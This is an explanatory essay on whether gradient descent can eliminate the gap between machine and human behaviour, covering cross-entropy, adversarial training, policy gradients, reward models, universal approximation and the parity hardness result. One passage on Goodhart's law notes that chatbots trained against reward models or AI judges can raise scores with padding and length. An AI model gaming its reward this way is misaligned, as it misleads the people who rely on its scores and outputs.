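# Can gradient descent eliminate the gap between machine and human behaviour?

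## Behavioural gaps, loss functions and gradient descent

Engineers use gradient descent to train nearly all modern AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. They choose a measure of how far a system's outputs are from the outputs they want, calculate which small changes to the system would reduce it, make those changes, and repeat, often millions of times. The method works on any error they can express in a suitable mathematical form. Some people therefore infer that it can remove any measurable difference between machines and humans. Others point to differences that have persisted despite years of expensive research.

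The dispute is easy to muddle because "the gap between AI and humans" can mean either that a machine scores worse than people on a task or that it acts differently from them, whatever its score.

### One step of gradient descent

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The usual kind is a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Its parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between units. A small chess-playing network may have a few million parameters, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions.

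Training needs a loss, a single number that is small when the model's outputs are close to the target and large when they are far off. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient of L is a list of the same length, and each entry is the slope of the loss along one parameter. A slope of +3 means that raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, so the parameter should go down. One update changes every parameter at once:

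θ_new = θ_old − η × (gradient of L at θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the update jumps over the low point, and if it is too small, training is very slow. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) defines backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for deep networks, as gradient descent applied to a network with many layers. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, which takes much less computation than using all of it.

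The loss has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the parameters change. A count of correct answers is not differentiable. A tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the count the same, so the slope is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the parameter. A human judge's verdict has no slope either, so in both cases engineers need a substitute they can train on.

A small enough gradient descent step lowers the loss on the data used to compute it, provided the gradient isn't already zero. There is no mathematical guarantee that repeated steps will reach the lowest possible loss or have any particular effect on quantities the loss leaves out.

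### Scoring like people and acting like people

The performance gap is the difference between a human score and a machine score on a task. It is a single number that changes sign when machines overtake people.

People in the same situation behave in different ways, some more common than others. We can write this distribution as P_human(behaviour | situation), the probability of each behaviour given the situation. The model has its own distribution, P_model(behaviour | situation). The behavioural gap is the distance between the two distributions.

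In chess, machines have closed the performance gap with humans but not the behavioural gap. Programs have played better than any human since about 2005. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) measured how often programs chose the move the human player made, using about 500,000 positions from online games at each of nine skill levels. Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, matched the human move 33–41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, matched it at most 46% of the time.

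The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weakened versions did, so the data don't support the idea that growing strength pushed the programs further from human play. The study does show that the performance gap and the behavioural gap change more or less independently. Chess sites weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches, so that ordinary players stand a chance. An engine tuned this way can win and lose exactly as often as a middling amateur, with a performance gap of zero, and still play moves that the amateur would not.

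McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained an AlphaZero-type network to predict the move a human made instead of the best move. The result, Maia, matched human moves up to 52.9% of the time. Adding look-ahead search, which AlphaZero depends on for its strength, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the figure to 57.1% with a successor, Maia-3. Gradient descent trained both the superhuman AlphaZero and the imitator Maia, and the choice of target determined which gap it closed.

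In image recognition too, two observers with equal scores can behave differently. If each is right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtracted this chance agreement and rescaled the rest, so that 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. People scored well above zero with one another. The score between people and sixteen standard networks of the time was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

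### Cross-entropy and a worked example

To train away a behavioural gap, one needs a loss that measures it. The usual choice starts from surprise. If a model gives probability q to something that then happens, its surprise is −ln q: zero for a certainty, and larger the less likely the model made the event. Write P for the human distribution, Q for the model's, and Σ for a sum over all the possible behaviours y. Three quantities follow:

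Human entropy: H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Cross-entropy: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

Kullback–Leibler divergence: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise at what people do. Entropy is the average surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor, because people are partly unpredictable. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the third line is just the second minus the first, and therefore

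cross-entropy = human entropy + divergence.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping P and Q can change its value. Human entropy doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Lowering the cross-entropy is therefore the same as lowering the divergence, as the lecture slides in LMU's *Information Theory for Machine Learning* show.

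Now suppose that people facing some choice take option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, while the model is at 50% for each. Let the model have one parameter, a logit z, which the formula q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability of A. At the start z = 0 and q = 0.5. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.082.

For this setup the slope of the cross-entropy works out as the model's probability minus the human one: 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the update is z = 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, which moves the model's probability of A to 55%. The divergence drops to 0.047, so a single step has removed more than two fifths of it. More steps continue the trend:

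| Steps taken | Logit z | Model's probability of A | Cross-entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 55.0% | 0.658 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 58.7% | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.779 | 68.5% | 0.611 | 0.0005 |

The cross-entropy settles at 0.611, the entropy of human behaviour, which is the irreducible loss. At this loss, the model is as unpredictable as people are and makes each choice as often as they do.

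The training program doesn't need to be given the 70% figure, only the individual choices of A or B. At the start, each A contributes a slope of −0.5 and each B a slope of +0.5. Over ten records with seven A's, the average slope is −0.2, the same as before.

Written text is also a record of human behaviour. Developers first train a language model to lower its cross-entropy in predicting the next fragment of human-written text, so this stage directly reduces the gap between machine and human writing. It seems to work. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares text from models that have had only this training with what users wrote on Reddit and in two large collections of chatbot conversations. The models score 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The measure sorts texts into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs,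 so it doesn't detect finer differences within a cluster.

### Whose behaviour?

Human behaviour varies across people, so anyone defining a loss to match it must specify which part of that distribution is the target. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents human behaviour as p(y | x, c), where y is the behaviour, x the person's characteristics and c the context (the full formula also includes relevant background knowledge). Without x, the target is the whole population, whereas fixing x might narrow it to novices, experts or one particular individual.

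In chess, developers explicitly choose which level of human play a model should match. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of Maia on players of nine different ratings, and each version best predicted the moves of players rated near those in its training games. A later version, Maia-2, is a single model that takes the rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes its objective as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes, so a model of weak players should blunder where they would.

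A model can achieve a higher match rate by being less varied than people. In the earlier example where people split 70/30, a model that always outputs A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while a model that reproduces the human split perfectly will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Maia-3's match rate of 57.1% therefore doesn't mean that a gap of 42.9 points remains. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because the always-A model gives zero probability to something people do 30% of the time, which makes its loss infinite.

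Current chatbots lean towards the always-A pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) presents people and models with scenarios that offer two courses of action, and defines the gap as the difference between the rates at which people and models pick a given action (20 points in the 70/50 example). In scenarios that divided the human annotators about evenly, twenty answers from the same model still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Across nine tasks, Huang and colleagues similarly found that the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation, a measure of spread. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained further on psychology experiments, reproduced 0.93, but it ranked 18th of 20 models at predicting individual people, where Claude Opus 5 came first. Which of these two models is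 closer to human therefore depends on whether the target is matching the human spread or predicting individuals.

Even a perfect imitator would show a measured gap slightly above zero, because any two finite groups of people differ a little. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated this difference by randomly splitting the participants in psychology experiments into halves and comparing them. On text experiments, the halves differed by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model differed from people by 0.10. The model's figure probably understates the gap in behaviour. Its repeated answers varied so little that Wu and colleagues instead asked it to state a distribution over the possible answers, and a system can describe a spread of answers without producing one.

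### Situations outside the data

A loss is an average over the situations in the training data. Engineers routinely hold back some data to check that a model hasn't merely memorised its examples, but the held-back data usually come from the same source. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those the model later meets. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so gradient descent doesn't close a gap that appears in a new situation. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that deep learning has separate phases for training and use, whereas people seem to have no such division.

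Suppose the worked example includes a second choice, where people take A only 20% of the time, but nobody has recorded this. If the model has a separate logit for the second choice, the gradient on that logit is zero and the model stays at 50% however long training lasts. If both choices share one logit, the ten steps that took the model to 68.5% on the first choice also take it to 68.5% on the second. The divergence on the second choice then rises from 0.19 to 0.50, while the measured loss falls at every step. Real networks share some of their parameters across situations. This often helps, since similar situations tend to call for similar behaviour, and it is why trained models are of any use on new inputs. But one can't tell from the loss whether sharing is helping or hurting in situations nobody has recorded.

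The image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested show a shift of this kind. On ordinary photographs, like those the networks had trained on, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time. On black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Those networks are old, and newer ones may do better on silhouettes, but their scores on photographs gave no sign of the difference. Maia's accuracy also fell on players rated above 1900, the upper limit of its training games.

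Can gradient descent drive the behavioural gap towards zero in the situations where people have measured it? If so, does the gap also vanish in other situations?

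## The argument that any measurable gap can be trained away

Optimists answer yes to both questions. Nobody seems to have written their whole argument down in one place, and most defenders state one or two steps and take the rest for granted. Reconstructed from their separate writings, it has five premises:

1. If a judge can detect a difference between human and machine behaviour, engineers can score it. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a score of this kind.
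2. Engineers can find a gradient for that score, or for a surrogate objective, a trainable quantity used in its place. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized".
3. A large enough network can represent human behaviour. The usual support is a theorem that Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*.
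4. Gradient descent will find such a network. The essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, expects sophisticated behaviour to emerge from simply training ever larger networks.
5. The network will go on behaving like people in new situations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, sets out the case that sufficiently varied data favour the most general solutions, though he doubts that he understands the matter well enough to judge it.

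The first four premises would close the gap wherever people have measured it, and the fifth would close it everywhere else.

### Turning detection into a number

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a human judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Mitropolsky lets any kind of agent be the judge. Half the time the judge talks to another agent of its own kind, and half the time to an imitator. If the judge guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for some small ε, Mitropolsky ranks the imitator as at least as intelligent as the judge. He argues that we can only observe from outside, so two things that no observation can tell apart count as the same. He also hopes that models could improve in a closed loop by imitating and questioning one another, but in March 2026 his group was still running the first experiments.

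A judge's success rate does measure the behavioural gap. Suppose again that people choose option A 70% of the time and the model chooses it 50% of the time. A judge who sees one choice does best by guessing "human" for A and "machine" for B, and is right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. A judge who sees a hundred independent choices by the same player can count the A's and will be right about 98% of the time. With enough choices, the judge can detect even a small difference, but if the model imitates people perfectly, the judge will be right only 50% of the time however many choices they see.

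A score of 50% doesn't prove that the imitation is perfect. Hernández-Orallo (2020) points out in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that an imitator may fool a judge because the imitator is good or because the judge is bad.

Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it needs only records of what people did. Minimising it minimises the divergence D(P‖Q) between the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q. To see why only a perfect match will do, take the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1, and set t = Q(y)/P(y):

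−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [Q(y)/P(y)] ≤ Σ P(y) [Q(y)/P(y) − 1] ≤ 0

The last step holds because each distribution adds up to 1. Equality requires Q(y) = P(y) for every behaviour y, so even a subtle difference between the distributions raises the model's loss above its minimum.

### A judge with a gradient

To use cross-entropy, engineers need a model that assigns a probability to each possible behaviour. Language models do this, but many systems that produce images or movements don't. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, found a way round this by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that sample x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity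 and the generator to lower it:

V = average of ln D(x) over real samples + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

The generator's loss rises when the discriminator correctly identifies its pictures as generated. The discriminator is a differentiable network, unlike a human judge, so backpropagation can carry gradients from its output through each pixel of a picture to the generator's parameters.

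What would a perfect discriminator do? Let p(x) be the probability of x among real samples and q(x) its probability among generated ones. Each x contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D) to V. The slope of this with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the 70/50 example, the best discriminator gives A a 0.7/1.2 = 58% probability of being human and B a 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% probability.

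Now let the generator face this ideal opponent. Write m for the average of the two distributions, (p + q)/2. Then D* is half of p/m and 1 − D* is half of q/m, so

V = −ln 4 + D(p‖m) + D(q‖m).

Both divergences reach their minimum of zero only when p = q, so the generator's best result is a perfect match. The discriminator then gives every sample a 50% probability of being real. In the example, V is −1.344, slightly above its minimum of −ln 4, or about −1.386.

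The two divergences add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that, with an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises this quantity rather than maximising likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. Both losses have the same optimum, but they penalise imperfect models differently. A model that always outputs A has an infinite cross-entropy, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence from people is only 0.117. Adversarial training therefore penalises a model less for leaving out rarer kinds of human behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of an extreme version, in which a generator trained for too long against the same discriminator turns many different random inputs into the same output.

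Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges, but their proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and updates made directly to the generator's distribution q. Real training updates the network's parameters, and it can stall where the gradient is zero. The researchers acknowledged that the networks lacked theoretical guarantees and, in their defence, pointed to their excellent results in practice.

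They also had to replace the generator's loss. Early in training, the samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives a sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit is only 0.001 in size, so the generator gets almost no guidance. Training the generator to raise ln D instead gives a slope of 0.999 and keeps the same end point. Patel notes that a discriminator much stronger than the generator stops giving useful feedback, so the discriminator that measures a gap most accurately may not be the best one for training the generator to close it.

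### Interrogators and onlookers

*Generalizing GANs* (Groß, Gu and colleagues, 2017) compares adversarial training with the Turing test part by part. The generator is the machine player, the source of real data is the human player and the discriminator is the judge. The main difference is that Turing's judge asks questions, while an ordinary discriminator has no influence over the samples it receives. The paper calls a wider family of methods "Turing learning", in which the discriminator may also ask questions and training need not use gradients.

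Groß and colleagues used a simulated animal to test whether it helps to let discriminators ask questions, which here meant controlling a stimulus. The animal has four internal states, each with its own speed of movement, and it responds to whether the stimulus is low or high. An observer can bring it into the higher states only by switching the stimulus as soon as the animal changes state, because otherwise it falls back at once. The discriminators controlled the stimulus in one set-up and watched it change at random in two others. The researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm 20 times for each set-up, and only the one with control recovered all five of the animal's unknown parameters accurately.

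This matters for the optimistic argument because most training data come from passive observation. A collection of conversations contains only the questions that people happened to ask, so a model could match all of it and still be recognisable as a machine when asked questions that nobody has tried. The opposite error is also possible. Groß and colleagues warn that discriminators may detect differences caused by the recording equipment, which can make it impossible to infer the behaviour.

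Hernández-Orallo expects human judges to plateau and would replace them with machines that learn which questions to ask. He also counts the Turing test among the tasks with a ceiling, since an imitator can't be better than perfectly human. A machine that matched the human distribution exactly would have a performance gap of zero but could never outscore people on the test. To build a machine that surpasses people, engineers have to train it on some other score, such as games won or proofs accepted.

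### Scores without a gradient

Scores of that kind rarely change smoothly with a model's parameters. A proof checker, for example, either accepts a proof or rejects it. Written text causes a similar difficulty for adversarial training. A small change in a parameter usually leaves the chosen word unchanged and occasionally swaps it for another, so gradients from the discriminator can't pass directly back to the generator.

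Policy gradients, a family of methods from reinforcement learning (training by reward), solve this by using the probabilities of the outputs. Let R(y) be the score of output y and Q(y) the probability that the model produces it. The expected score is J = Σ Q(y) R(y). Q changes smoothly with the parameters even when R is a bare yes or no. Since the gradient of Q is Q times the gradient of ln Q,

gradient of J = Σ Q(y) R(y) × (gradient of ln Q(y)).

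The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so engineers can estimate it by sampling many outputs and scoring each one. They then adjust the parameters to make the high-scoring outputs more probable. This works even when the score is a count of correct answers, which has no useful slope, because training follows the slope of the probability of a correct answer instead.

A score ranks an output but, unlike a true gradient, does not indicate how to improve it. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 receive no reward, and if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce. In Patel's essay, a debate between two invented characters, the believer expects this obstacle to shrink as models improve, because once a model succeeds one time in a hundred, training can raise its success rate to 10 percent and then 90 percent.

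The 70/50 example shows a worse problem for the behavioural gap. Suppose engineers freeze the best discriminator and use its outputs as the reward, 0.583 for A and 0.375 for B. If q is the model's probability of choosing A, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit is q(1 − q)(0.583 − 0.375), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the model past the human rate of 70% and towards 100%. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this only because the discriminator keeps learning. Once the model chooses A more than 70% of the time, A becomes evidence of a machine, and the reward for A drops below the reward for B.

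Chatbot developers do something close to freezing the judge. People can't rate millions of outputs, so developers ask them to compare a limited number of pairs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The developers then use policy gradients to train the chatbot to give answers with a higher r. They are now training for people's predicted approval, rather than for their actual approval or for resemblance to them. This may partly explain why chatbots give such uniform answers to questions that divide people.

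Goodhart's law also applies. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, trace the idea to Charles Goodhart's remarks on monetary policy. They cite evidence that language models acting as judges favour long answers and are swayed by citations and formatting, whether or not the content is correct. A chatbot trained against such a judge can raise its score with padding. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the original model, which limits both the damage and how much the training can change.

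### Tasks that are easy to check

Many tasks, such as solving a Sudoku puzzle, are far easier to check than to do. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls a task verifiable when people agree on what counts as a good solution, checks are fast, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked on a continuous scale. Where a check gives only a yes or no, he suggests averaging over many examples.

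His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has worked on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. The argument doesn't need its fifth premise for such a problem, because people care only about the situation in training. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) likewise reports very fast progress in programming and mathematics, where a system can alternate between generating an answer and checking it with unit tests or Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

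Wei's other evidence is weaker. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without most of his properties would have trouble becoming popular, so popular benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and a defender can always class a task that AI fails to solve as impossible. His forecast that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years of 2025 is easier to test.

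Many tasks are harder to verify. MIT Sloan's article on *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes programmers shipping AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed, because the systems produce more than people can audit. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating all such tasks as one kind. Some are hard to verify only because the checks are expensive, and those checks can be done with enough money.

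Checking whether behaviour is human-like is easy in some ways and hard in others. The records show who produced each sample, and a machine discriminator can judge thousands of samples in seconds. But a judgement about a single sample can be very noisy, as the 60% figure above shows. And in a new situation, the model can't be compared with people until someone has observed what people do in it, which is slow. Wei's law therefore supports optimism about the performance gap more than about the behavioural gap.

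### Room for human behaviour in a network

This training can work only if some setting of the parameters makes the network behave like a person. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, can approximate virtually any function as closely as one likes if it has enough units. Their proof is more general, but the case of a single input shows why this is possible. A hidden unit can produce a smooth step from 0 to 1, and subtracting a second step, placed slightly further along, leaves a bump. Bumps of different heights, side by side, can trace any continuous curve, and narrower bumps trace it more closely.

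Hornik and colleagues concluded that a network's failure must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Human behaviour isn't deterministic, but a network can output the probability of each behaviour, which is a fixed function of the situation. Others have since extended the result to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous functions that turn one sequence into another, over a bounded range of inputs. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) proves that a single layer is enough under suitable conditions.

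These theorems don't specify how large the network must be. With ten bumps per input, the simple construction needs 100 bumps for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Trained networks need far fewer units because real data have structure they can exploit, but the theorems don't guarantee this. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n data points exactly. A big enough network could therefore memorise every existing record of human behaviour and still act in any way on other inputs.

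Landgrebe and Smith believe that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, but even they accept that representational capacity is not the obstacle. They object that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas human behaviour depends on circumstances that keep changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate. In principle, the circumstances could be treated as more inputs, but this helps in training only if somebody has recorded them.

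### Gwern's case from text prediction

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, in 2020. Human writing, he argues, is a by-product of human thought, so a model can predict it really well only by capturing the logic, facts and motives that produced it. He follows the loss downwards in bits per character (surprise calculated with logarithms to base 2), using deliberately rough figures:

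| Loss in bits per character | What the predictions reflect |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Real words, spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | The level of people who guess the next character |

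The drops in loss get smaller as the abilities get more impressive. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits for each of the sentence's 73 or so characters. Gwern estimates that forgetting that someone in a story died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character on average. A good model therefore differs from people mostly in reasoning and in understanding cause and effect and other people's intentions. Gwern asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted every text as well as a person could.

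This argument has two weaknesses. First, the 0.7 bits measure how well people guess, so a model that reaches that figure has matched people at guessing. To write as people write, it would have to reach the entropy of the text itself, and human guessers may well fall short of that too. Second, the loss is an average. A model can beat people on names, quotations and turns of phrase, lose to them on reasoning, and still have a lower average loss, because errors of reasoning add so little to it. The sceptic in Patel's essay claims that models had already overtaken people at predicting the next word by 2023, when they were plainly unable to do every job that involves writing. Patel himself thinks that a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour, but he doubts that developers can get near it without a new source of data.

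Gwern had long doubted the argument himself. It seemed to him too much like a magic trick, because computer science has many methods that solve everything in theory but need an impossibly large computer in practice. Training might have required more text than exists, or the models might have kept absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because of GPT-3's experimental results. Its loss had kept falling in line with earlier trends, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

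### Theorems and bets

The first three premises are mathematically sound for an ideal judge and a network of unlimited size. Enough observations will expose any fixed difference between two distributions, and both cross-entropy and the ideal adversarial game reach their optimum at a perfect match. An expected score has a gradient even when the score itself has none, and some network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. Whether a particular discriminator or reward model detects the differences that matter, and whether the required network is practical, are empirical questions.

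The assumption that gradient descent will find the right parameters is empirical, and it has held up very well so far. It is riskier to assume that the match with human behaviour will survive in new situations. Landgrebe and Smith stress that the standard theory of generalisation assumes that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, but the fifth premise concerns cases where they don't.

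## Gaps that gradient descent may be unable to close in principle

The universal approximation theorem concerns only what a network can represent, and training still has to find the right parameters. Gradient descent searches for them using only the slope of the loss at each point, so it may not find them in any realistic time, even for a behaviour the network can represent. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) points out that researchers usually study what a network can represent separately from what gradient descent can learn.

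In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on several simple tasks whose solutions the networks could represent. In one task, the input is the height of a bent line at 100 evenly spaced points, and the network must output where the line bends and how sharply. A single layer of units can do this exactly, because the bend at any point is the height at the previous point, minus twice the height at the point itself, plus the height at the next point.

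Even so, training was very slow, and the output stayed inaccurate near the bends. The researchers proved that the number of steps required grows at least as fast as n^3.5, where n is the number of points, so doubling n multiplies this minimum by about 11. When they built in the assumption that the same calculation applies at every point and rescaled the inputs, the number of steps no longer depended on n. Without these changes, even a deeper network missed the fine detail at the bends.

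### Getting stuck

The classic worry is that gradient descent will stop at a bad local minimum, a point where every small change to the parameters raises the loss, although some distant setting has a much lower loss.

Bad local minima have proved less of an obstacle in very large networks than researchers once feared. A flat point traps gradient descent only if the loss curves upwards from it in every direction, and a large network has billions of directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one flat point in a million would be a minimum in a network with 20 parameters. With a billion parameters, there would be practically none. This is only a rough argument, because curvatures in real networks aren't independent. A large network also usually has many different settings that fit the same data, and training needs to find only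 one.

Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss in some simple cases. Lecture slides from ICTS (2018), a research centre in India, present a theorem by Brutzkus and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer, trained on two classes of data that a straight line or plane can separate. Under these conditions, every flat point of the loss is a global minimum, and gradient descent reaches one after a limited number of updates. The theorem is only mildly reassuring, because a single unit could separate such data.

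A loss without bad local minima can still be hard to minimise. The single-layer version of the bent-line task has a bowl-shaped loss, but training was still slow. In other tasks, the gradient contains almost no information about which way to move the parameters.

### Odd or even

The standard example is parity. The task is to determine whether a string of bits (ones and zeros) has an odd or even number of ones in a secret subset of positions. If the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, the answer for the string 10110 is odd, because all three positions contain ones. Changing the third bit makes the answer even, while changing the second has no effect.

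*The subset parity learning problem* describes the task as a game. One player picks a subset at random. The other commits to a network, a way of choosing its starting parameters, and a training procedure before receiving random strings with the correct answers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used networks with ten hidden units per bit, more than enough to represent every possible parity. As the strings got longer, accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

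A short conventional program can find the subset easily. Let v₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other positions. Suppose the strings have three bits, and the examples show that 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even. Only oddness matters, so we can work with remainders after division by two:

v₁ + v₂ = 1

v₂ + v₃ = 1

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first line from the third gives v₃ = −1, which has remainder 1. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. This method is called Gaussian elimination. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits. For 30 bits, 40 random examples suffice more than 99.9% of the time.

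Gradient descent has trouble because the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one. To see why, write h(x) for the correct answer to string x (+1 for even, −1 for odd), p(x) for the network's output, and g(x) for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

Only the second average depends on the secret subset, and it measures how strongly g is correlated with h. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are completely uncorrelated with each other. A given g can't be strongly correlated with many mutually uncorrelated functions at once, just as an arrow can't point along many perpendicular axes at once. If G² is the average squared length of g(x), the squared correlations with all the possible targets add up to at most G². Averaging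 over the targets gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / number of possible targets.

A 30-bit string has 2³⁰ subsets of bits, or about 1.07 billion. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is at most G/√(2³⁰) = G/2¹⁵ = G/32,768. The rest of the gradient is the same for every subset.

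Such a small signal is easily lost in noise. Averaging over N random examples reduces the noise in the estimated gradient by a factor of about √N. If the noise from a single example has size G, reducing it to G/32,768 takes roughly 32,768² examples, or about a billion. By this estimate, one informative step of gradient descent takes about as many examples as there are subsets to try.

The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't help. The problem also arises with inputs other than bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound for targets that apply a repeating function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs.

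### Sudden breaks in the world

A more popular argument against gradient descent starts from the claim that the world isn't smooth. *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* points out that changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and that a proof either holds or doesn't. The essay concludes that gradient-based training alone can't produce superintelligence and recommends evolutionary search, which tries many variants and keeps the best.

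Gradient descent only needs the loss to change smoothly with the parameters. This is possible even when outcomes are abrupt, as when policy gradients are used with yes-or-no scores. The loss in the parity theorem is also differentiable, and learning fails there because the gradient contains so little information about the target.

Flat slopes cause trouble when they are built into the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network whose output passed through a staircase with 55 steps, so its slope was zero almost everywhere. Using a surrogate objective that replaced the steps with smooth ramps made training possible, but it was slow and sometimes failed completely. A different update rule, which also made small local changes but didn't follow the gradient, solved the problem efficiently. Engineers can therefore avoid some of gradient descent's failures by using another training method.

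### Loopholes in the parity result

The bound on the gradient doesn't quite prove that gradient descent can't learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The average gradient contains almost no information about the subset, but the exact gradient on a single known string can reveal whether that string is odd or even, and forty such answers are enough to work out the subset by elimination.

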